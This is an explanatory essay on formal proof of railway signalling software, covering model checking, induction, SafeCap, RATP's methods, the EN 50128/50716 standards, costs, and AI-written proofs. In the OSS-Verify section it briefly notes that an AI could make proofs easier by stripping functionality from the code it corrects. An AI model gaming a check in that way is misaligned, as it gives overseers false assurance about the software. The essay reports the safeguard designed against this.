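An interlocking with 300 relays has 300 Boolean variables, each with two possible values, which gives 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most of these may be unreachable, but the rest can still be too many to check one by one, which is known as the state explosion problem. Ter Beek and colleagues cite a systematic study in which two well-known model checkers, SPIN and NuSMV, could verify interlockings only for small railway networks.

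Engineers can shrink the model by removing whatever cannot affect the property. This works well for interlockings, since a signal at one end of a station rarely depends on points at the other end. Engineers can also divide the network and verify each part separately.

A bigger gain came from SAT solvers, which work on formulas instead of visiting states. A SAT solver takes a formula of Boolean variables and either finds values that make it true or establishes that there are none. It can rule out enormous numbers of combinations in one step. If the formula requires L to be true, for example, the solver rules out every combination with L false. Eriksson writes that modern solvers efficiently handle formulas with several million variables.

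In bounded model checking, engineers search for a fault by giving the solver a separate copy of the variables for each moment in time. The formula describes a starting state, a number of permitted steps and a violation at the end. For 300 variables and 20 steps, this takes 21 copies, or 6,300 variables. The search finds any violation within 20 steps but does not check for later ones.

Induction can prove a property for any number of steps. As with a B invariant, the property must hold at the start and every step must preserve it. Blanc and Ordioni call these two checks initiation and consecution. Unlike in B, the solver works on a program that was not written with a proof in mind.

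### Two conflicting routes

In this invented example, two routes, A and B, cross each other. Each has a signal and a lock that reserves the route.

```
STATE      lockA, lockB, greenA, greenB      all false at the start
EVENTS     lock A        only if route B is unlocked
           clear A       only if route A is locked     (signal A turns green)
           close A       at any time                   (signal A turns red)
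           release A     only if signal A is red       (route A is unlocked)
           and the same four events for route B
           one event per step
PROPERTY   the two signals are never both green
```

The property holds at the start, when both signals are red, but the single-step check fails. The solver may begin from any state with at most one green signal, including one in which both routes are locked, signal A is green and signal B is red. Because route B is locked, the event "clear B" can occur, and both signals are then green.

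The interlocking can never reach a state with both routes locked, so it is not at fault. But the formula allows that state because it assumes only that the signals are not both green. Blanc and Ordioni call this result indeterminate. They distinguish it from a falsified property, for which the solver has found a real run from the start to a violation. After an indeterminate result, an engineer studies the failed step and adds a lemma, a further property that rules out the impossible state.

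This example needs two lemmas: a green signal implies that its route is locked, and the routes are never both locked. Neither is enough by itself. Without the lemma about green signals, the solver could start with signal A green over an unlocked route while route B is locked, and then clear B. With both lemmas, every event preserves all three properties:

| Event | Why the properties still hold |
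|---|---|
| lock A | Route B is unlocked, so the routes are not both locked afterwards |
| clear A | Route A is locked, so route B is unlocked and signal B must be red |
| close A | Turning a signal red cannot break any of the properties |
| release A | Signal A is red, so no green signal loses its lock |

The events for route B work the same way, so no sequence of events makes both signals green at once. The solver has to prove the lemmas along with the original property, because if the engineers assumed them, a mistake in the locking would go unnoticed.

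The proof also depends on only one event happening per step. If the interlocking could lock routes A and B in the same step, both checks would pass because neither route would be locked yet. Somebody therefore has to show that the real equipment handles requests one at a time, or add simultaneous requests to the model.

A variant called k-induction can reduce the need for lemmas. The solver assumes that the property holds in k consecutive states, instead of one, and tries to prove it for the next state. It also checks that the property holds in the first k states. Increasing k excludes more of the impossible states, because many of them cannot follow a long sequence of states in which the property holds.

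In the example, a longer run is not enough by itself. With both routes locked, signal A can switch between green and red any number of times before signal B turns green, so a bad run exists for every k. If the solver also requires all the states in a run to be different, the proof succeeds at k = 4 without any lemma, though the formula is larger. The longest remaining bad run has only three good states. Both routes are locked throughout, and A alone is green in the first state, neither signal in the second, and B alone in the third. In the next step both are green.

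Counterexamples from real systems are much harder to read than this one because they can contain thousands or even millions of values, most of them unrelated to the fault. Eriksson's method translates the values back into railway terms and selects the relevant ones. It keeps a part of the requirement if changing the truth of that part would change the result, and chooses among the rest using a ranking of how interesting each concept is. It then does the same for the definitions of the selected concepts. If an interlocking omits a necessary check of some input, the explanation could lead an engineer to that input.

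### From pilots to routine use

Ter Beek and colleagues date the first papers on model checking of interlockings to 1990 and 1995. Two early projects used a prover based on Stålmarck's method, a forerunner of today's SAT-based techniques. The Swedish company Prover Technology and its predecessor Industrilogik sold tools built on this method during the 1990s. Early projects modelled small networks or parts of them, and the properties they checked were mostly design rules, such as that opposing signals are never both green. After 2000, Prover combined SAT solving with induction and could verify larger stations.

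RATP and Prover then developed a tool called Prover Certifier. In 2009 they tried it on the interlocking of Paris metro line 3bis, in parallel with conventional testing. It went into regular use for the interlockings of lines 1, 4, 8 and 12, which Thales supplied. RATP also gave the tool to Ansaldo for the zone controller of line 3, the trackside computer that monitors where trains are and calculates how far they may move. Bonvoisin reports that neither supplier had to change its usual development process.

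Another French company, Systerel, has a solver called S3, which Alstom has used on interlockings for metro lines in Amsterdam, Lusail and Guadalajara. The French national railway, SNCF, began using it in 2023 on its newest interlockings, from Hitachi and Thales, and was still doing that work in 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, RATP applied S3 to a new family of interlockings that uses relays, the older technology, instead of software.

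### RATP's own proofs

In 2010 RATP began to do such proofs itself, as part of the safety assessment it carries out after the supplier has validated the software and before the line opens. It named the method PERF, for "Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model", and first used it on the onboard computer of line 5 and the CBTC system of line 13.

PERF's translators convert programs in SCADE, Ada or C into a common modelling language, HLL, in which all variables advance together from one cycle to the next. Engineers add the assumptions and the properties, and a SAT-based solver tries to prove the properties by induction. The method covers application software and configuration data but, as Dmitrieva notes, not low-level software. Blanc and Ordioni add that the translators for C and Ada are designed for automatically generated code and are hard to use on handwritten programs. *B-PERFect*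 extends the method to software developed in B, which gives RATP a separate check on programs that already have proofs.

Translation can introduce errors. Blanc and Ordioni describe a trial in which engineers translated a B-based specification of a train-tracking function into HLL and tried to prove five properties that were supposed to hold in the original. The failed attempts revealed typing errors and mistranslations. Size was also a problem, because the track description for just one of line 5's five zone controllers took 150,000 lines of HLL.

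Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that every use of PERF had revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed, early enough to correct them before the line opened. He also credits proof after development with cutting validation work by about 25%. If the claim about bugs is right, it is strong evidence against relying on tests alone, because the suppliers considered their validation complete. But Bonvoisin's division promotes the method, and he doesn't say how many bugs it found or describe any of them.

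Halchin and colleagues, from RATP and Prover, describe a later RATP project in the conference volume *Reliability, Safety, and Security of Railway Systems* (Milius, Collart-Dutilleul and Lecomte, 2023). They examined the function of a CBTC system that records which blocks of track are occupied. Another function uses this record to decide how far the following train may go, so a block wrongly recorded as free could cause a rear-end collision. The engineers expressed "no rear-end collision" as a checkable requirement that, for every train, the record contain an occupied block behind the train's real position.

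The program has only reports of where the trains are, and these can arrive late or not at all. The engineers therefore modelled its surroundings, including moving trains, track equipment, neighbouring computers, and radio messages with delays and losses. Without such a model, a solver can produce false counterexamples from inputs that could never occur together. The engineers then have to exclude these with extra constraints, each of which might also exclude something that can really happen.

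They ran the solver on three simplified layouts and eight models with data from the real line. The supplier confirmed some of the resulting counterexamples as bugs and changed the code or the system specification. Others depended on track layouts that the line does not have. The rest required several simultaneous faults and delayed or lost messages, and the supplier considered them too improbable to need correcting.

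Halchin and colleagues report several safety-critical bugs without giving a number, but the supplier's confirmation makes their evidence stronger than Bonvoisin's general claim. Most of the errors involved the timing of messages between computers. This helps explain why earlier checks missed them, since suppliers normally verify the system design and each computer's software separately. The result also depended as much on the model of the radio as on the solver, because a model with instant, reliable messages would have hidden most of these errors.

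### SafeCap in Britain

Most computer-based interlockings on British main lines use Solid State Interlocking (SSI), a 1980s design, or its successors. All sites share the same core software, but each has its own "geographic data", a program that determines when a route may be set and when points may move. Minkowitz reports in *Rule-Directed Safety Validation of SSI-Based Interlocking Application Data Models* that SSI-based interlockings had failed on site and left the railway in unsafe states. Wrong conditions for moving points were the root cause of all the reported incidents. Network Rail, which runs the main-line infrastructure, then required its suppliers to check for such errors automatically.

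Minkowitz's employer, Alstom, built its own tool for this. The tool starts from one state, executes the parts of the program that could lead to a violation, and continues from each new state until it reaches an unsafe one or no new states remain. It found known errors, including commands to move points without checking that they were free to move.

SafeCap, which grew out of research at Newcastle University, checks a site program without searching through its states. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The tool takes the signalling plan and the site program as inputs. It runs the program symbolically, with unknowns in place of particular values, to list every kind of change the program can make to the state. A theorem prover then checks each change against each safety property, using induction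 over a single step.

A typical interlocking has about 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible states, but checking 50 properties against 10,000 changes requires proving only 500,000 statements. Doubling the number of variables squares the number of states, but the number of statements grows only in proportion to the number of changes. In three projects the proofs took 3, 37 and 265 seconds on a 16-core computer. According to Systra's *SafeCap*, the whole job takes a couple of days, including setting up the tool and writing a commentary on the results.

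Engineers derive the properties to be proved from Network Rail's standards. One is that the interlocking commands points to move only after checking that no train is on the track sections over them. Another is that setting a route locks every part of it. Iliasov and colleagues consider it "almost hopeless" to prove the complete absence of collisions, because drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and pass red signals, and trains must sometimes share a platform or couple together. SafeCap therefore shows that the program follows the signalling rules. Expert review and operating experience support the rules themselves.

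By 2022 the team had verified 26 British interlockings, six as trials and 20 for live projects. The total had passed 60 by the time of *The SafeCap trajectory* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), and the number of properties had grown from 40 to 136 in three years. In the trials, SafeCap found both the planted errors and the ones already known. Systra, whose engineers worked on the tool, says it also found errors that the people running the trials had not known about. Some of the errors found in the trials would have let points move under a train, but all the errors were in data sets that were not in service.

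Some of the violations reported on real projects were errors that needed correction. Others were weaknesses that could not yet cause harm but might after a change to an apparently unrelated part of the program. Some were deliberate exceptions, such as allowing a train to shunt back and forth in a siding without a new route for each move, and the rest were false alarms. The developers do not publish how many violations fell into each group, so the number of dangerous errors that SafeCap has prevented is unknown. In a sample of five projects, the prover proved 99.7% of the statements, but the remaining statements cannot be counted as separate errors because one mistake can leave many unproved.

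Many false alarms arise for the same reason as the failed step in the two-route example. To save computing power, SSI programs often test one condition and infer others from it. For example, a train frees the parts of its route in order, so the program may test only that the last part is free and infer that the earlier parts are free too. A prover that considers one step at a time can start from an impossible state in which the last part is free but an earlier one is still locked, and it will report a violation. The engineers then add a property for the order in which the parts become free, and prove that too.

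Other false alarms arise because a property omits an exception in the standards, or because the model allows something that cannot happen on a railway. The team corrects the property or extends the model. A careless correction could hide a real error, so the team also reruns the tool on violations already confirmed by hand, to check that it still reports them. A signalling engineer classifies the findings before the client receives the report, which shows each violation on the track plan and in the site program, without logical notation.

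An industry group led by Network Rail approved SafeCap for automated verification in British signalling projects. In 2022 it had an advisory role, supplementing the manual checks and tests but replacing none of them, so a person could still catch an error that SafeCap missed. The developers want the tool to take over some of this manual work, and in 2023 they were still preparing the safety case for that. *Configurable Interlocking Verification* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports continued use on live projects and proposes naming each set of properties, so that everyone involved can tell which checks the tool has made and which someone else still needs to make.

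## Did regulators, standards or customers require proof?

A few railway operators have required formal proof of signalling software, but the European software standard never has. CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2001), better known as EN 50128, was published after SACEM had been in service for 12 years and Meteor for two. The standard recommends proof as one way to check the most critical software, but a supplier may choose another, and assessors have to respect that choice.

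### Three editions of the standard

CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standards, approved EN 50128 in November 2000 and published it in March 2001. National standards bodies had until November 2003 to withdraw any conflicting standards. The second edition was CENELEC's *EN 50128:2011* (2011). CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), numbered EN 50716, replaces both that edition and a separate standard for software on board trains. The deadline for withdrawing the old standards passed on 30 October 2026.

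All three editions apply mainly to new software and major modifications, so they did not require railways to reassess programs already in service. The first two also left commercial matters to the contract between customer and supplier.

*Applications of formal methods, modelling and testing strategies for safe software development*, by Fantechi, Ferrari and Gnesi, describes such standards as compromises. Manufacturers want to keep development cheap, certification bodies give cost less weight, and railway operators want to balance the two. Because agreement is slow, a new edition typically takes about ten years. The 2011 edition did not mandate any particular development method.

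### What "highly recommended" means

An annex to the standard lists techniques and rates each one at every safety integrity level (SIL). In the 2023 edition, SIL 1 and SIL 2 always share the same ratings, as do SIL 3 and SIL 4. The ratings have these consequences:

| Rating | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Use the technique |
| Highly recommended | Use it, or record the reasons for using something else |
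| Recommended | Consider it as part of a package; no reasons needed for leaving it out |
| No recommendation | Choose freely |
| Not recommended | Avoid it, or record the reasons for using it |

Artificial intelligence and machine learning are rated "not recommended" at SIL 1 to 4. CENELEC's draft amendment, *Railway Applications* (2026), was open for comment from April to June 2026. It would add guidance to clear up misunderstandings about AI without changing the fundamental requirements.

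Formal proof appears in the table for checking software components. These four rows determine whether a supplier needs it:

| Technique | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Recommended | Highly recommended |
| Static analysis | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
| Dynamic analysis and testing | Highly recommended | Mandatory |
| Test coverage for code | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

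Static analysis means examining a program without running it, for example by tracing how data moves through the code or holding a design review. Test coverage measures how much of the code runs during testing.

For SIL 3 and 4, CENELEC approves two combinations of techniques. Both include dynamic testing and test coverage, but one adds formal proof and the other adds static analysis. A developer who uses either one does not have to justify leaving out the other highly recommended techniques.

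Suppose a supplier writes a SIL 4 train controller and proves nothing about it. If the supplier analyses the code statically, tests it and measures test coverage, it has used an approved combination of techniques and need not explain the lack of proof. If it also skips the static analysis, it has used neither approved combination and must record why its alternative techniques are adequate, in its software quality assurance plan or a document the plan refers to. The assessor may reject the explanation.

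Testing is harder to avoid because it is mandatory at SIL 3 and 4 and part of both combinations. Matra did no unit tests on Meteor's proved software. Under the 2023 table, a supplier with the same proofs would still have to test its components, although it could reach the required coverage during integration tests.

Formal methods also appear in a table of modelling techniques. MathWorks, which sells modelling software, points out that the 2023 edition highly recommends them at every SIL, while earlier standards did so only at SIL 3 and 4. This is correct for modelling, but ten techniques in the table have that rating and the developer needs only one of them, so a state diagram or a truth table is enough. For checking components, formal proof is still only "recommended" at SIL 1 and 2.

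The rules for configuration data are looser still. Formal proof that the data is correct is highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4, but neither approved combination of techniques includes it. A supplier can use tabular specifications, functional tests, checklists and design reviews instead.

The 2023 edition does not make formal methods compulsory, although some descriptions of the standard say it does. Railway News' *EN 50716*, for example, lists them as a requirement at SIL 3 and 4. Bonvoisin writes that EN 50128 likewise did not forbid processes based entirely on tests, though it highly recommended formal methods for the most critical software. The introduction to the 2023 edition states that nobody knows how to prove a fairly complex safety-related program free of faults, particularly faults in its specification and design.

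### What assessors and authorities can refuse

For software at SIL 1 to 4, the supplier or the customer must appoint an assessor. This person or body judges whether the safety evidence for the software is sufficient, as an independent safety assessor does for a whole system. The assessor may belong to the supplier, the customer or a third party, but must be organisationally independent of everyone working on the project.

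Assessors can read all the project's documents, watch tests and ask for more verification. The supplier needs their agreement on the scope and contents of its validation plan. At the end, they judge whether the software is fit for its purpose and list every departure from the standard.

If a supplier uses an approved combination of techniques, the assessor must accept the combination as valid and may question only whether the supplier applied it correctly. An assessor who prefers proof therefore has little basis for rejecting a SIL 4 program that the supplier properly analysed and tested. The rule also protects suppliers that use proof, because an assessor cannot reject proof for being unfamiliar.

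Under the standard, the supplier may not release the software for operation without authorisation from the validator, a member of the project team who reviews all the evidence. Validators may not design or write the software, and at SIL 3 and 4 they may not report to the project manager.

A public authority decides whether the railway may use the finished installation. On main lines in the European Union, Directive 2016/797 requires a national safety authority to authorise trackside signalling before it enters service. The authority can refuse if the evidence does not show that the installation meets the directive's essential requirements. CENELEC wrote EN 50716 partly to cover those requirements, so a supplier can draw on the standard for its evidence whether or not it uses formal proof. Metros, where most of the early proofs were done, follow national rules instead of the directive.

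SACEM is the clearest case of an approval body asking for more proof, since the certifying authorities wanted the engineers to verify the postconditions as well as the code. But RATP was both the customer and the certifier of its own trains, so the demand did not simply come from an outside regulator. French institutions later built B into their procedures. Boulanger reports in *The use of formal method for developing railway safety critical software* that a French laboratory had its accreditation extended to the B method in 2000, a year before EN 50128 came out.

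### What customers demanded

RATP made the most direct demand. In 1993 it began funding the development of Atelier B into an industrial tool, and in 1995 it required Matra to use B for Meteor's automatic train protection. No amount of testing and static analysis would have met this requirement.

By the early 2000s, when RATP started to renew its older metro lines, it could no longer insist that suppliers use B. European public procurement rules required fair competition, and only Alstom and Siemens used the method. RATP's new tender clause asked bidders to prove the safety level either with B or with another method of "equivalent proving capacity", and left it to them to demonstrate the equivalence.

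The clause did not guarantee a formal proof. Bonvoisin reports that some suppliers still used semi-formal notations such as SCADE, which do not provide proof. He attributes this to the procurement rules together with the European standard EN 50128, which recommended formal methods but also made test-based processes legitimate. The standard may have weakened RATP's position in these negotiations, because a supplier could cite it to defend its usual process. Bonvoisin does not explain how RATP judged whether a method was equivalent.

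RATP responded by giving suppliers a proof tool and later doing proofs itself. It also went further than the standard in checking configuration data. In 2009 it redesigned a tool called OVADO, which checks a line's data against safety properties written in the B language. It has since used the tool on lines 1, 3, 5 and 9.

According to ClearSy, New York City Transit asks suppliers of communications-based train control (CBTC) to demonstrate, using formal methods, that their system prevents trains from colliding. ClearSy sells such demonstrations and does not quote the contract. Bonvoisin confirms that ClearSy had carried out a system-level proof for a New York line by 2016, but not that the operator had required it.

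If ClearSy's description is accurate, New York specified a result, whereas RATP had specified a method. A supplier could not meet New York's demand just by developing its software in B, because a collision can also result from how the trains, trackside equipment and operating rules work together. Specifying a result also avoids favouring suppliers that already use a particular method.

RATP began a similar project in April 2016, following New York's example. Its CBTC system, OCTYS, lets it replace one supplier's equipment with another's. This avoids dependence on a single company but makes it very difficult to ensure that the safety demonstration is complete, and the suppliers' ownership of their designs adds to the difficulty. RATP therefore had its own reason to seek proof, unrelated to any rating in a standard.

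In Britain, Network Rail required suppliers to check interlocking data automatically, but did not prescribe formal proof.

### How common is proof?

No published count shows what share of SIL 4 signalling has a formal proof. Surveys and counts of research papers give only indirect evidence.

Basile, ter Beek and colleagues (2018), in *On the Industrial Uptake of Formal Methods in the Railway Domain*, surveyed 44 people, half from academia and half from industry, at a 2017 conference on railway safety. Of these, 93% had used formal or semi-formal methods in at least one industrial railway project, personally or through their team. Interlocking was the most common application, at 61%. Tools from the B family were the most popular, followed by about 40 others with only a few users each.

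The 93% of respondents with project experience cannot serve as an estimate for the industry, because the conference attracted people already interested in formal methods. The survey's margin of error, 10.5 percentage points at 85% confidence, depends on a guess that 1,000 people use formal methods in railways. It also assumes a random sample, but the respondents all came from one conference. The sample could also bias the figure downward, since companies that keep their methods confidential may not send anyone to such events.

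*Formal Methods in Railways* (Ferrari and ter Beek, 2021) examined 328 research papers published between 1989 and 2020. Only 79 (24%) involved industry. Most offered examples or experience reports, and only about five (1.5%) contained full case studies. Model checking appeared in 47% of the papers and theorem proving in 19.5%.

These figures measure research activity. They may include one paper or none from a supplier that proves every product, and several about a university trial that no railway adopts. The study also defines formal methods broadly. The most common language, at 18%, was UML, a diagram notation that lacks the exact meaning a proof needs. B was used in 15%.

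The last five years of the period account for 44% of the papers, but some of the increase may reflect research grants rather than orders from railways. Those were the first years of Shift2Rail, a European research programme with a budget of nearly €1 billion, which treated formal methods as fundamental and funded several projects on them.

Rizopoulos, Olsson and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2020 and concluded, in *Research Directions Regarding the Adoption of Formal Methods*, that most organisations developing signalling systems had yet to adopt formal methods successfully. They found only a few studies of adoption, one of which identified the need for expertise and the expected effort as two of the main barriers.

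### Did the standard spread the use of proof?

SACEM's engineers wrote their proofs in the 1980s, and Meteor was carrying passengers before CENELEC approved EN 50128, so the standard cannot explain why proof began in Paris. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Railway standards* states that the CENELEC railway standards took account of successful projects, including SACEM and Meteor, but it does not identify which provisions came from them.

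The standard also does not explain why suppliers differed. All of them faced the same ratings after 2001, yet Alstom and Siemens used B while others relied on tests or semi-formal models. Alstom's predecessor had led the SACEM project, and Siemens had taken over Matra's business, so both had experience with proof that began with work for RATP. Thales and Ansaldo first used proof on Paris lines after RATP gave them its tool.

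This pattern suggests that customers mattered more than the standard, but it comes from a handful of companies, and their technical history may have mattered as much as their customers. Suppliers also used proof where RATP had no authority. Siemens continued to use B in New York, and Alstom applied a solver to interlockings in several cities outside France. A company that had already paid for the tools and trained its engineers may have had its own reasons to keep using proof.

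Ter Beek and colleagues, however, argue that aligning formal models with EN 50128 and its successor made formal methods more credible and encouraged their adoption. Several of them have spent their careers on formal methods in railways, and one works for CLEARSY, so they know the field well but have an interest in its success. They also don't compare this adoption with what would have happened without the standard.

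According to Rizopoulos and colleagues, engineers at General Electric's signalling division reported pressure to comply with the CENELEC standards and pressure from clients for rigorous, formal specifications. They also had help from academics and enough time before the product launch to experiment. The division adopted Stateflow, a semi-formal modelling tool, one project at a time. The standard influenced how the company worked, but the result was better models, not necessarily proofs.

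Legislation is not the only source of demand for formal methods, since the operator RATP kept paying for proofs that no standard or law required. Some professionals claim that it is, but Rizopoulos and colleagues, who report this view, disagree with it.

The best argument for the standard's influence is that it made proof easier to get accepted as evidence. SACEM's supplier had no set procedure and had to persuade a special committee that its proofs counted. Since EN 50128, a supplier has been able to cite a European standard that highly recommends proof, and under the 2023 text an assessor has to accept it as part of an approved combination. This lowers the risk of investing in proof, even for a supplier whose customer has not asked for it. It also helps companies that sell proof tools. In the survey by Basile and colleagues, 36% of respondents chose easy integration into the CENELEC process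 as one of the most important qualities of a tool, while 14% chose low cost.

People skilled in formal methods also became easier to find after EN 50128 appeared. Bonvoisin recalls that they were hard to find until the mid-2000s, but that by 2016 universities around the world taught formal methods and several specialist companies offered expertise. The timing fits the idea that the standard sustained a market, but Bonvoisin attributes RATP's confidence in its skills to this teaching, RATP's partnerships with the specialist companies, easier tools and steady work on its own lines.

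## What did proof cost, and how is AI changing the cost?

Formal verification requires engineers to write a specification, model the software's surroundings, develop tools and learn to use them, write proofs, and repeat part of the work whenever the software changes. In 2026, AI systems made writing proofs far cheaper. The cost of the other work has fallen less, and on the railways it was probably the larger share even before then.

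### Where the money went

Without suitable tools, the formal methods work on SACEM took 120,000 hours. Writing the new specification took two-thirds as long as the proofs.

Meteor's engineers had to guide their prover through only 8.1% of the obligations, and the engineers of the Roissy shuttle through 3.3%. How long this took depends on how many obligations one person can finish in a day. The two rates in this table are assumptions, chosen to give a plausible range:

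| | Meteor | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations proved with guidance | about 2,250 | about 1,440 |
| Person-days at 15 a day | 150 | 96 |
| Person-days at 5 a day | 450 | 288 |

At 220 working days a year, Meteor's guided proofs would have taken one engineer between eight months and two years. The real effort was probably greater, because the counts cover only the finished model. Engineers also had to investigate obligations that turned out to be false, correct the model and prove the affected parts again. The table also omits the time they spent writing general proof recipes at Roissy.

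Even so, guided proof was unlikely to be the largest expense. Meteor's model had 115,000 lines of B. Writing it would have taken as little time as the guided proofs only if each engineer wrote more than 250 lines a day, assuming the slower proof rate, or more than 750, assuming the faster one. Hardly any engineer could keep up that pace while making the text match a requirements document. RATP's own validation was an additional expense.

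The cost of tools and training is harder to estimate because several projects share them. RATP helped pay for Atelier B and trained its own staff. It also built separate tools to check the configuration data of SACEM and Meteor, but Bonvoisin writes that these tools proved very difficult to maintain and master over a long period. Their successor, OVADO, works for different lines and suppliers, so engineers who learn it on one project can use it on the next.

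The amount of proof work a change requires depends on how far its effects spread. If engineers rewrite a component of a B model without changing its specification, they have to prove that component again, but the proofs of the components that call it still hold. Changing the specification can affect many of those proofs.

### What the railways saved

RATP's figures for PERF, its method for proving finished software, are the most specific. The first use on a project costs about as much as conventional validation, largely because engineers have to adapt the tools to the supplier's way of developing software. The cost falls sharply for later versions, where engineers must check what a change affects and whether it has broken anything. These savings could explain the 25% cut in overall validation work that Bonvoisin reports.

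An invented example shows how these statements could be consistent. Suppose conventional validation takes 100 person-days for the first version and 40 for each of five later changes, or 300 in total. If proof also takes 100 person-days for the first version but saves 25% overall, the total is 225, which leaves 25 for each change. Without any changes, proof would save nothing. Meteor's software never needed modification, so a line like that would not have saved money this way.

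Bonvoisin doesn't state how many projects or changes the 25% covers, or how RATP measured it. The figure applies only to validation, so if validation makes up 40% of a project's cost, a 25% cut saves 10% of the total. The estimate comes from a division that promotes the method, but it is more credible because Bonvoisin admits that the first use saves nothing.

Suppliers can also save by dropping tests, as Matra did with Meteor's unit tests. GEC Alsthom saved nothing on testing for SACEM, probably because the proofs were done at a different stage. Meteor's engineers proved each component as they developed it, so the proofs could replace tests that would otherwise have followed.

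The benefits of avoiding faults are harder to count. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) points out that investigators and accountants can add up the costs of a failure, while a bug corrected in time has hardly any measurable consequence. The paper cites an estimate that almost half the cost of a large software system over 25 years goes to finding and fixing bugs. If so, preventing bugs could save a lot, but the estimate is for software in general and doesn't show how much of that cost proof would remove.

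Proof can also let engineers take steps they would otherwise consider too risky. Bernardi and colleagues report that CompCert, a formally verified compiler, let Airbus improve the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%. A compiler can make programs faster by rearranging their instructions, but a mistake could introduce a fault that was not in the source code, and formal verification reduces that risk.

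None of the railway figures here comes from a fair comparison, which would need two comparable teams to build the same system, one with proof and one without, and then follow both systems through years of changes. Users and vendors supplied the figures, usually after choosing the method themselves. The figures show that some organisations found proof affordable, but not that it would be cheaper for everyone.

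### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Outside railways, proof often took far more work. seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would change how much work proof takes. A language model may write invalid steps, but a proof checker rejects them and the model tries again, so people need not read every line of the proof for mistakes.

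In October 2026, less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the proofs. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, which specializes in formal methods.

The project, OSS-Verify, avoided most of the usual specification work by reusing tests. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail. The developers of many open-source libraries already maintain fuzz harnesses, small programs that feed a library many random inputs to see whether it crashes. OSS-Verify compiles a library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a family of processors. It adds checks that make the program crash on an invalid memory access, which might otherwise corrupt data unnoticed.

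Software then combines this program with mathematical models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the statement to prove. The program must end normally, without invalid memory accesses or failed assertions, for every input smaller than 64 MB, every response the modelled operating system can give, and every arrangement of memory. Some harnesses also check, for example, that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, so proving that such a harness never fails proves that property too.

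Claude writes the proof for Rocq, a program that checks each logical step. If Claude finds a bug, it corrects the library, the software generates a new statement for the corrected program, and Claude proves that instead. This could let Claude make the proof easier by removing functionality, because a program that does nothing never crashes, just as a controller that refuses every request never causes a collision. OSS-Verify therefore penalises corrections, gives credit for proving which inputs a correction affects, and records every correction for audit.

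The project covered 239 harnesses. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines for a program of about 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is about 33 lines per instruction. The proofs total about 180 million lines. At 100 lines a day, a person would need about 8,000 years to write them, though a human expert would probably have looked for much shorter proofs.

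Claude found hundreds of bugs in the process. Some appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which random testing is unlikely to reach. OpenNET reports that one was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Writing beyond the end of a buffer can let an attacker take control of a program, so finding these bugs is useful even to someone who never looks at the proofs.

The guarantee is limited because the models cover only single-threaded programs that contain all their library code in one file. They exclude programs that load libraries while running, and they exclude hardware errors. Generating the proofs also uses many tokens, the units of text that a language model processes and that providers commonly charge for. Lim and colleagues list the token cost among the things that still need to fall. The work now takes little expert time, but computing has become a separate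 expense.

OpenNET describes two further results that did not rely on fuzz harnesses. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, follows the published specification. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that the interpreter matches a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. These proofs cover much more of a program's behaviour than a proof that it never crashes, but they require a specification. Zlib already had a written one. For Python, the project compared the new interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs, and the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The disagreements, perhaps 850 programs, were known edge cases. These tests were still useful because the proof cannot show whether the formal description matches the real CPython.

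### Signal's encryption

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published a proof about Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that DeepMind's AlphaProof Code agents wrote over three million lines of proof in Lean, another proof checker, to verify Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. Even a sound encryption protocol can fail if programmers implement it incorrectly, and a proof at this level covers the implementation as well.

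EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives the total as about 6.5 million lines. The two figures may count different parts of the work, and DeepMind's own figure is the safer one to use for what its agents wrote. EconoTimes also explains that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not Signal's whole library.

This proof is closer to railway work than most of OSS-Verify because of what it proves. Any program can be required never to crash, so one template works for 123 libraries. Cryptographic protections are specific to a protocol, and somebody has to define what an attacker can do and what must stay secret. A signalling engineer has to write similar definitions for trains and routes. A train controller's computer might never crash and still let a train into an occupied section. If the computer does crash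 and the hardware applies the brakes, the usual result is a delay.

category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a smaller project, a proof that every transaction the company's system accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, when AI agents were much worse at Rocq. The company would not be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of it, which would leave an engineer with about one day of work, but nobody repeated the proof to measure the saving.

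### The specification became the bottleneck

Lim and colleagues argue that the difficulty has moved from how to prove something to what to prove. Their main example is a small library, written for illustration, that reads data in pieces. In simplified form, its reading function does this:

```
read(length):
  IF position ≥ size THEN return nothing
  IF length > size THEN length := size       wrong: should use size - position
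  copy length bytes, starting at position
  position := position + length
```

Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and a program reads 40 bytes twice. The first call copies the first 40 bytes and moves the position to 40. In the second call, the function does not shorten the request because 40 is less than 64. Only 24 bytes are left, but the function copies 40, so it reads 16 bytes beyond the end of the data.

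The fuzz harness opens the data, reads once and closes it. The position is zero on the first read, so the wrong condition gives the same result as the right one. A proof about this harness is therefore correct for every input up to 64 MB, but it covers only one way of using the library. Anyone who takes it as a proof about the library will miss a bug that an ordinary user could trigger.

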